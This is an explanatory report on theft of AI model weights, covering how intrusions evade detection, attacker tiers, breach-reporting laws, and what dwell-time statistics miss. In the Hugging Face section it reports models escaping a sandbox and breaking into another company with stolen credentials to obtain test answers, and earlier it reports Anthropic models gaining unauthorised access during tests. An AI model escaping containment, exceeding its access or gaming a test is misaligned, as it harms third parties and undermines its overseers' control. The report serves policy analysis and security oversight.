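# Undetected Intrusions and the Limits of Breach Reporting for AI Model Weights

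## Model weights, intrusions and breach reports: the basics

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A training program adjusts them, using very large amounts of text and other data, until the model performs well. The weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies the files and has suitable computers can run the model. Governments have therefore begun to treat the theft of weights as a matter of public safety as well as of trade secrets. California and the European Union now require the largest developers to report certain security breaches to an authority.

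Rules of this kind form a breach reporting regime, and a developer can report only what it knows. A developer that has never reported a theft may never have suffered one, may have had its weights copied without anyone noticing, or may have noticed an event that the law did not require it to report. To tell these cases apart, a regulator or auditor has to know how thieves steal weights, what evidence they leave, and how that evidence leads to a report.

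### Why anyone would steal weights

Most later work on the subject starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND. It concentrates on weights because they are the product of computing power, training data and years of technical improvement. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of its structure, but may be able to infer it from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares weights with stolen research ideas. A thief needs computers, data and engineers to act on an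 idea, but can use a weight file at once.

Rival companies have an obvious interest in obtaining a model's weights. The Next Web, in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had accused the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and DeepSeek, among others, of copying its models. Copying a model without its weights usually means training a new model on its answers, which produces an imitation, whereas the weights are the model itself. A state has a further reason to want the weights, because a developer that sells access over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but has none of these controls over a stolen copy.

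Most thefts are discovered because something is missing, but copying model weights leaves the original files in place. The model keeps answering customers, so nobody at the company has a particular reason to look. The company also cannot get the copy back. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The public learned of those leaks because copies circulated online. An intelligence service would have no reason to publish its copy, so the known cases are a poor guide to what spies have done.

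### How an intrusion unfolds

An intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system, whether or not the intruder takes anything. Most of the evidence is in logs, the time-stamped records that computers keep of events such as logins, file reads and network connections. A theft of weights by an outsider has roughly five stages.

The intruder first has to get in. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual summary of investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, lists the exploitation of software flaws as the most common way in, followed by phone calls in which the attacker talks staff into granting access. RAND's much wider catalogue lists 38 routes to the weights, including bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's software and planting a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a device. Signs of entry can include a login from an unfamiliar address, a crash on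 an internet-facing server, or a help-desk ticket asking for a new login device.

The intruder then tries to stay hidden, either by installing a concealed program, called a backdoor, or by continuing to use a real employee's password. Companies monitor their laptops and servers with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity and raises alarms. Many edge devices, the firewalls and VPN gateways between the internal network and the internet, cannot run EDR, and Mandiant found intruders settling on these devices for that reason. A backdoor may show up as an unknown file or as small, regular connections to an outside machine. An intruder who uses valid passwords and the system's own administrative tools also leaves records, but they look like an administrator's ordinary work.

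From this foothold the intruder moves between systems, collecting passwords and raising his own permissions. Typical traces are a login between two machines that do not normally connect, or an account that suddenly gains new rights. Mandiant also describes attacks on hypervisors, the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. Hypervisors often cannot run EDR either, and an intruder who controls one can create a virtual computer that the company does not manage.

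The intruder then has to find the weight files. Developers keep weights mainly in data centres, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, noted that some are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND lists these extra, less secure copies as one route to theft. If the storage system logs file reads, this stage leaves a record. But Mandiant has seen intruders clone whole virtual disks from the layer beneath the virtual machine, which let them extract databases of accounts and passwords without logging in to the machine that held them. The same method should work on weights stored on a virtual disk, and the machine's own logs would not record the copying.

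The last stage is exfiltration, copying the data to a place the intruder controls. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and RAND expected their size to make theft easier to monitor or prevent, because a sudden surge in egress (data leaving the network) stands out. But a thief can avoid a surge by sending small portions over many weeks or carrying a drive out of the building. Skilled intruders also wipe logs and falsify the dates on files, which according to Mandiant makes it nearly impossible to reconstruct when data left.

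An insider skips most of these stages. An employee with authorised access to the weights does not need to break in or hide, and the only trace may be a file read that looks like normal work. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a significant one.

### Who the attackers are, and which of them developers plan for

RAND ranked attackers in five tiers of "operational capacity" (OC), based on the resources an operation can draw on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the definitions unchanged in 2026.

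| Tier | Roughly comparable to | Typical operators |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable person with his own tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; stronger groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
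| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

OC4 operations are routine for major powers, and the leading states can each run more than 100 a year. RAND paired each tier with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that describes the protection a system needs to withstand that tier. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop anyone to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

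In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", and later work has mostly tried to specify what reaching it would take. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is a first standard for AI data centres. Thiergart directs an SL5 task force that aims to raise the odds that leading laboratories can withstand state attacks by 2028 (Foresight Institute, *Lisa Thiergart*, 2026). The budgets in the table date from 2024 and probably overstate what an attacker now has to spend. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead author, Nevo, expected AI models to strengthen poorly resourced attackers, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes adversaries who use AI to work faster and more widely with fewer resources.

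Anthropic has acknowledged some of its own limits in writing. Under a 2025 version of its safety policy, since replaced, it tested whether its security standard was "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For the most capable models, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even teams backed by top-tier states could not cause catastrophe with stolen weights, which Anthropic takes to mean roughly SL4. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. Its own plan includes research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, which implies that it does not yet have such security.

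Other developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, have, like Anthropic, signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets a minimum standard. Each signatory names the attackers it will defend against. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the list must at least cover outsiders who do not work for a state, and insiders, a category that includes a model copying itself out. Developers must also consider "other expected threat actors" in light of what their models can do, which leaves them considerable discretion over foreign intelligence services. *After Mythos* (2026), by the think tank IAPS, argues that most leading AI companies are vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as to states.

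### Ransomware and espionage

Whether a company learns of an attack also depends on the attacker. Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files, and often destroy the backups, to demand payment. They must contact the victim to get paid, and by then the victim's systems have usually stopped working. Mandiant finds that ransomware victims often learn of the intrusion from the attackers.

Unlike extortionists, spies gain nothing by contacting their victim, and they lose a great deal if they are discovered. A spy who keeps access to an AI developer after stealing one model can also steal the next, which will follow within months. Mandiant reports that espionage groups, and North Korean IT workers who take jobs at foreign companies, prioritize quiet, long-term access. Their dwell time, the time between the start of an intrusion and its detection, is therefore much longer than that of extortionists.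 Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but the experts were in a position to know.

A clean record is therefore fairly good evidence that no gang has stolen a developer's weights and tried to extort money for them. It is much weaker evidence that OC4 and OC5 attackers haven't stolen them.

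### What breach reports are for

Lawmakers require breach reports for several reasons. A report lets an authority warn other companies that the same intruder, using the same software flaw, may already be inside their networks. It can bring the victim help from government agencies that know the intruder's methods. Reports collected over time show policymakers which defences fail and how often. Having to report breaches also gives managers a reason to spend money on security before one happens.

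The balance among these purposes is different when model weights are stolen. People whose customer records are stolen can change their passwords or watch their bank accounts. When weights are stolen, the developer loses a trade secret, but the danger falls on people nobody can identify in advance. The warning therefore has to go to governments, which can prepare for the model being used without its safeguards. Kodama and Chen note that the European code requires a report to give the root cause and the chain of events, which other developers could learn from. Deterrence is harder to achieve, because a company that neglects its logs will also discover fewer incidents that it has to report.

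### The reporting chain

A theft of model weights leads to a breach report only if six steps all succeed. A machine must record the theft, the company must keep the record, somebody must notice the record, investigators must recognise the event as a theft of weights, the event must meet the legal definition of a breach, and the company must report it.

The recording step fails when the intruder stays on equipment that writes no useful logs. The keeping step fails when the intruder wipes the logs, or when the company deletes them on schedule before anyone has a reason to read them. The time a company keeps its logs is called the retention period, and a long intrusion can easily outlast it.

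A company can miss an incident even when its records are complete. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a misconfigured test environment run by another company. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had missed the incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests. No weights were stolen, and the models had little reason to hide from Anthropic, yet the records went unread. Because Anthropic had kept them, it could still find the incidents later.

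Organizations sometimes learn of an intrusion through external notification, meaning that a government agency, a security firm, another victim or some other outsider tells them. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had exploited a flaw to use its models beyond their assigned work, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

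Even a company that detects an intruder may be unable to determine what the intruder copied. Mandiant warns that organisations with gaps in their logs may have to assume and disclose the worst case. A less cautious company could truthfully report that it has found no evidence of stolen weights, but a regulator would learn very little from that.

Whether a developer must report a theft it has detected depends on which law applies. The European code lists the exfiltration of weights as a reportable breach in its own right. Under California's SB 53, unauthorised access to weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that knew a foreign service had copied its best model would therefore owe California no report under that provision until someone was hurt.

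Finally, the company has to send the report. In California, a large developer, which the law defines as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to do so. The maximum fine for one concealed theft is therefore less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

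## What starts the reporting clock in each law

Each law defines when a company's duty to report a breach begins, and that definition determines whether a developer that found a theft late, or only suspected one, has broken any rule. New York and Illinois have followed California in passing reporting laws for AI developers, and both kept its condition that a theft of weights must lead to death or injury before it has to be reported. The European Union's code is stricter, and several general cybersecurity rules may also apply.

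### How to read a reporting law

To judge what the absence of a report means, a reader needs five things from the text of the law.

1. The awareness trigger is the state of knowledge that starts the deadline. Common wordings are "discovers", "determines", "becomes aware" and "reasonably believes".
2. A harm condition makes a breach reportable only if it has caused a stated injury or loss. Some laws have none, and others use a lower threshold, such as an event that could cause a loss.
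3. The deadline may run in hours, calendar days or business days, and a short first notice often precedes a fuller report.
4. The recipient may be a state office that keeps the report confidential, a national cyber agency or the investing public.
5. The preservation duty sets which records the company must keep, and from what date. If it begins only with the report, it cannot save logs that the company deleted before anyone noticed the intrusion.

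The wording of the trigger usually matters more than the number of days allowed. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company that finds a theft after two years and reports it within the week is on time. If it runs from a determination, the company also controls how long it takes to decide, unless the law limits that too. If it runs from reasonable belief, the clock starts while the company still has doubts. A report can be overdue on the day somebody finds the theft only if the trigger includes what the company should have known.

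Under a law with a harm condition, the clock does not start until the company knows about the theft, the injury, and the link between them.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds:

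- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", broadly the risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in one incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

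A developer has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. For a theft of weights, that means also discovering the resulting injury, which may never be possible. An intelligence service that used a stolen model to plan an attack, for example, would be unlikely to disclose it. The law also has a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but on its plain wording that rule covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone is therefore not reportable under this rule, even if it may soon hurt many people.

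The short report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. It goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts it from public-records requests. From 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report containing only anonymised, aggregated information. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the state's publications whether a particular developer has ever reported anything. The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote names only large developers, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

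SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer may stay silent about a theft that has hurt nobody, but would take a legal risk by publicly claiming that its weights were safe. An auditor will therefore learn more from a written answer to a direct question than from the absence of a report.

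New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in its final form on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, the 72-hour reporting period starts with either "a determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger stops a developer from delaying the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion. But New York copied California's harm condition for weight theft word for word, so its shorter deadline does not apply to a theft that hurts nobody.

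New York may be able to tighten its law more easily than California. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* notes that the department has broad power to make rules, which California's office lacks. The New York office could probably ask for more detail in reports, but it probably could not drop the harm condition, because that condition is part of the statute's definition.

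Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Most of the act, including the reporting duty, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has only the reasonable-belief trigger, again with a 72-hour deadline, and requires reports to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the signed law has the same deadline and harm condition for weights. From 2028, large developers must also have an annual independent audit, including a detailed assessment of their internal controls. An auditor may therefore see evidence of a theft that the developer had no duty to report.

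None of the three laws sets a period for keeping logs. All three require developers to keep the unredacted versions of documents they publish in redacted form for five years. The laws may not last in their present form, since a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

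### The European code and the AI Act's definition

The European Commission's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 9.3 of its *Safety & Security Chapter* gives signatories five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The clock starts when they "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident", and the duty also applies if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the breach. The glossary defines exfiltration as access to weights or their transfer out of secure storage, by the model itself or by any unauthorised actor, so an intruder opening the files without copying them would count as exfiltration.

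The first report goes to the Commission's AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable. It must give the incident's start and end dates, or best estimates of them, and describe the chain of events and the company's response. Signatories must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If they lack some of the information, they must say so in the report.

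Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep documentation of an incident for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. This covers what the company gathered about a known incident and does not set a retention period for raw logs. One recital states that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a signatory becomes aware of an incident, and concludes that companies need tracking processes beforehand. Measure 9.1 also requires signatories to look outside their own systems, for example at police and media reports, and to tell users and other third parties how to report incidents.

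The Code lists weight theft, but the duty to report comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to "serious incidents". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Theft of weights is not among these results. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A signatory could therefore argue that silent copying which has harmed nobody is not a serious incident, and that Measure 9.3 sets a deadline only for thefts that have already done harm.

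The argument has some force, but for companies that signed the Code, the better reading seems to be that a breach can start the five-day clock without causing further harm. A theft that killed somebody would already fall under the Code's separate ten-day deadline for deaths, so the five-day deadline for breaches would have little purpose if it also required such harm. The Code also tells signatories to interpret its measures in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. And copying an asset whose value depends on secrecy may itself be serious harm to property. Still, a company reluctant to report could use the text as a defence, so an auditor should ask each signatory which reading it follows.

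A developer that has not signed, such as Meta, must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. It has not committed to Measure 9.3, so the Act's narrower definition applies to it directly.

| Law and status | What starts the clock | Harm condition for weight theft | Deadline and recipient | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | "discovering the critical safety incident" | "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days, Office of Emergency Services | Full versions of redacted publications, five years |
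| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | "a determination", or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | "results in death or bodily injury" | 72 hours, new office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | "results in death or bodily injury" | 72 hours, emergency management agency and attorney general | Same, plus audit reports for as long as a model is deployed and five years after |
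| EU Code, Measures 9.3 and 9.4, expected of signatories since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident" | None in the Code, but possibly one through Article 3(49) | Five days, AI Office | Incident documentation, five years |

All three state laws also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

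### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 tested the states' shared definition. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models had done it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what happened. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers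 to the test. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without help, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report any of this to a state. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, went through the definition that the three states share. Three of the four categories require actual harm of a kind that did not occur, which left only deception by the model. There the authors found every element open to dispute:

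- The models may have deceived OpenAI by getting round its restrictions to obtain the answers. They may also simply have used every available means to finish the task, and public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide it.
- The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This evaluation was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, and as far as the authors knew nobody had planned for an attack on a real company.
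- The incident had to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The authors thought this the hardest element to satisfy, since nobody suffered physical injury and the financial damage was limited.

KQED interprets the second element differently, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text, because the exclusion depends on what an evaluation was designed to elicit. Both readings lead to much the same result, since a developer has no duty to report if any one element is missing.

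Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a regulator often needs a report to find out whether an event involved deception or increased risk, while the state laws require the developer to settle those questions before a report is due. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when they have caused no harm. The case against such a wide duty came up at public meetings in June about a federal reporting rule, where several participants warned that a low threshold would swamp the agency with reports of little value. That worry is reasonable for a rule covering thousands of companies, but weaker for the handful that train the largest models, few of which can expect to report a weight theft often.

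The definition would have worked no better if the agents had copied another laboratory's unreleased weights. The states would not have required that laboratory to report the exfiltration, because it caused no death or injury. The European code fits the facts more easily, because Measure 9.3 lists cyberattacks as well as the exfiltration of weights. OpenAI has signed the code and plainly knew of its models' involvement by 21 July, so on the broader reading its first report was due by 26 July at the latest. The Commission's power to enforce began only in August. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but the public knows of the case because two companies chose to describe it. KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, and that other developers may have had failures they did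 not disclose.

### General cybersecurity rules

Several older rules apply to many kinds of companies, and an AI developer may fall under some of them because of its customers, contracts or shareholders.

The broadest American rule, under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), does not yet bind anyone. It will require companies in 16 sectors to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a qualifying incident has occurred. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Such reviews can take up to 90 days, according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026)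 in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, so this one could last until late December. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

As proposed, CIRCIA would come closer than the state laws to covering weight theft. Fein and colleagues list four effects, any one of which would make an incident reportable, even if the affected system is not itself critical infrastructure. The first is "substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability", which would probably include the secret copying of a developer's main asset. A large developer would probably count as part of the information technology sector, although many participants at CISA's meetings asked it to narrow the definition of a covered company. Companies would also have to preserve log entries, forensic evidence and other incident data for at least two years after their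 last report.

Companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose an incident to investors under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. To prevent stalling, the form requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident". The US attorney general can postpone the disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety, which could well happen when a foreign state has stolen a leading model. The rule does not apply to privately held developers with no SEC reporting duty.

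The EU's NIS2 directive works through national laws and covers listed sectors, including cloud computing and data centres. Article 23 requires an early warning within 24 hours of "becoming aware of the significant incident", a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. An incident can be significant if it could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. For cloud and data-centre providers, a 2024 implementing regulation also counts an incident as significant if it has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets, which describes the theft of weights well. But developing AI models is not itself a listed sector, so a developer's coverage depends on whether it also counts as a cloud or data-centre provider.

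Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company 72 hours to notify a data protection authority after "having become aware" of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under European Data Protection Board guidelines, a company becomes aware when it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. The company may investigate briefly first, but it should already have measures in place to establish quickly whether a breach has happened. Applying this rule to model weights first requires deciding whether the files contain personal data. The Board said in a 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so the answer may differ from model to model.

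A clause of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) requires American defence contractors to report a cyber incident to the Department of Defense within 72 hours of discovering it, if it affects a system holding certain sensitive defence information. The definition includes "potentially adverse" effects, so the duty to report does not depend on proof of theft. In *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*, Starks (2026) reported in October that similar rules for federal contractors generally, also with a 72-hour deadline, were close to completion.

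The DFARS clause is also unusually specific about preserving evidence. Once a contractor discovers an incident, it must preserve images (complete copies of storage) of all known affected systems, along with relevant monitoring and network-capture data, for at least 90 days after it reports, so that investigators can examine the evidence themselves. But an image shows a system only as it was when the image was made. If the intruder left a year earlier, and the company has since rebuilt the server or deleted its logs, little evidence may remain.

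| Rule and status | What starts the clock | Threshold | Deadline and recipient | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, final rule under White House review on 10 November 2026 | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Four kinds of serious effect, as proposed | 72 hours, CISA | Logs and other incident data, two years (proposed) |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05, since December 2023 | Incident "determined by the registrant to be material" | Importance to investors | Four business days, public filing | None set |
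| NIS2, Article 23, through national laws | "becoming aware of the significant incident" | Actual or possible serious disruption, loss or damage | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month, national authority or response team | None set in Article 23 |
| GDPR, Article 33, since May 2018 | "having become aware" | Breach of personal data that may put people at risk | 72 hours, data protection authority | Documentation of every breach, no period set |
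| DFARS clause 252.204-7012, in defence contracts | Contractor "discovers a cyber incident" | Actual or potential effect on systems with covered defence information | 72 hours, Department of Defense | Images and monitoring data, 90 days after the report |

The table shows the GDPR deadline as adopted. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours.

### When a company should have known

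All the triggers so far depend on what a company has actually learned or decided. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, also treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known of it "by exercising reasonable diligence", if that is earlier than the day it found out. The regulations define reasonable diligence as the "business care and prudence" expected from someone trying to comply with the law in similar circumstances. The organisation must then notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. It must also tell the federal health department and, in larger cases, the news media.

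HIPAA also starts the clock as soon as any employee or agent, other than the person who committed the breach, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. A hospital therefore cannot excuse a late report by saying that a junior analyst saw the alarm but never told the security chief.

Suppose a company's EDR software raises an alarm in month 3 of an intrusion, nobody reads it, and the company finds the intruder in month 14. Under California's wording, the incident, even if reportable, would be discovered only in month 14. Under HIPAA's, a regulator could argue that a careful company would have read the alarm in month 3. The 60 days would then have ended in month 5, and the report would be nine months late when the company first learned of the theft. New York and Illinois fall somewhere between, because it is arguable whether a company has "learned" facts that its software recorded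 but none of its staff read. Records can go unread even at a leading developer, as Anthropic's test records did until events at OpenAI prompted a review.

European regulators have sometimes reached a similar result without an explicit "should have known" clause. In December 2020 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000, partly for notifying a breach late. Twitter's American company had recognised a possible breach by 3 January 2019, but its Irish company, which was legally responsible for the data, did not learn of it until 7 January. The commission held that the Irish company should have been aware by 3 January.

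A standard of this kind gives companies a reason to read their own alarms, but the regulator has to show what a diligent company would have seen. That is easy if an unread alarm survives and hard if the company recorded little. If a skilled intruder left no trace that a diligent company would have noticed, the deadline starts no earlier than it would under an ordinary discovery rule.

### A theft found after fourteen months

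Suppose that an intelligence service copies a developer's best model in January 2027. The developer finds out on Wednesday 1 March 2028 and is immediately certain of what happened. No one is known to have been hurt. The developer has signed the European code, has shares listed in the United States, sells access to its models in Europe and holds a Pentagon contract. Suppose also that by then CIRCIA has taken effect as proposed.

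| Rule | Who must hear of it | Latest date | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Nobody | None | A report falls due only after a death or injury |
| EU Code | AI Office | 6 March, then every four weeks | Whether Article 3(49) excludes a theft without harm |
| CIRCIA | CISA | 4 March | Whether the final rule covers the developer |
| SEC | Investors | 7 March, if the company finds the theft material on 1 March | The company's own judgement, and any delay the attorney general grants |
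| NIS2 | National authority or response team | Warning 2 March, notification 4 March | Whether the developer counts as a cloud or data-centre provider |
| GDPR | Data protection authority | 4 March | Whether the weights, or anything else the intruder took, contained personal data |
| DFARS | Department of Defense | 4 March | Whether the intruder reached systems with covered defence information |
| HIPAA | Patients and the health department | 30 April, or earlier if the company should have known | Whether the intruder reached patient records |

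A developer with all these connections might send half a dozen reports in a week, all on time. None of the deadlines counts the fourteen months in which a foreign service could run the model without the authorities knowing. Even HIPAA's clock would start earlier only if patient records were involved and no one had acted on an earlier warning.

The three state offices that receive reports about dangerous AI models would receive no report from the developer. The other reports would be mostly confidential, so the public might learn of the theft only from the SEC filing, and companies may omit technical details from that filing if disclosing them would hinder their response. Competing developers with the same security weakness would depend on an authority to warn them. If the company had deleted its logs from early 2027, it could report only an approximate date and might be unable to say how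 the intruder got in or which other models he copied.

If the developer were privately held, had not signed the code and had no European cloud business or defence data, most of the table would not apply. Only CIRCIA would be likely to require a report, and it was not in force as of 10 November 2026.

The outcome is less certain if the developer finds an old backdoor on a storage server in month 14 but has no record of what data left the server. The European code still applies if the developer suspects an exfiltration "with reasonable likelihood". The code does not define that phrase, and the developer is the first to judge whether its suspicion qualifies, using whatever records it has kept.

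## What dwell-time figures measure and what they miss

The best-known measure of how long intruders go unnoticed is Mandiant's global median dwell time, which was 14 days for 2025. It covers only intrusions that somebody found, and most of those had little in common with the quiet copying of a model. It therefore doesn't show how long a thief can expect to stay hidden, and a developer can't use it to conclude that a year without alarms means its weights almost certainly haven't been stolen.

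### How Mandiant calculates the figure

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the firm's own investigations of targeted attacks between 1 January and 31 December 2025. A case enters the data when a victim brings Mandiant in, so the sample leaves out companies that dealt with the intruder themselves, hired another firm, or never noticed the intrusion. SecurityWeek (2024) similarly cautioned that an earlier edition's statistics reflected Mandiant's own cases, not intrusions worldwide. Mandiant does not publish the number of cases, but the 17 industry shares in its 2025 breakdown are all consistent with a total of 412. If that is the total, the 5.8 per cent of intrusions that lasted between one and five years amount to about two dozen cases.

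Dwell time runs from the first evidence of malicious activity to the day the victim detected the intruder or learned of the intrusion from someone else. In practice, the first evidence is the earliest trace that still exists when investigators arrive. If the company has deleted its logs from the first months, or the intruder has wiped them, the start date will be too late and the dwell time too short. This error affects long intrusions most, including those involving the BRICKSTORM backdoor, which averaged 393 days.

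Mandiant then sorts the cases by length and takes the middle one, the median. A median suits such data because a few very long intrusions would dominate the mean. If five intrusions last 3, 9, 14, 60 and 1,800 days, the median is 14 days and the mean is 377. But the median would still be 14 days if the longest intrusion had lasted ten years, and for model weights the longest intrusions matter most.

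### From 416 days to 14

Mandiant's series goes back to 2011. The last column combines all victims who first heard of the intrusion from somebody else, including the attacker.

| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Victims who learned from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 94% |
| 2012 | 243 | 63% |
| 2013 | 229 | 67% |
| 2014 | 205 | 69% |
| 2015 | 146 | 53% |
| 2016 | 99 | 47% |
| 2017 | 101 | 38% |
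| 2018 | 78 | 41% |
| 2019 | 56 | 53% |
| 2020 | 24 | 41% |
| 2021 | 21 | 47% |
| 2022 | 16 | 63% |
| 2023 | 10 | 54% |
| 2024 | 11 | 57% |
| 2025 | 14 | 48% |

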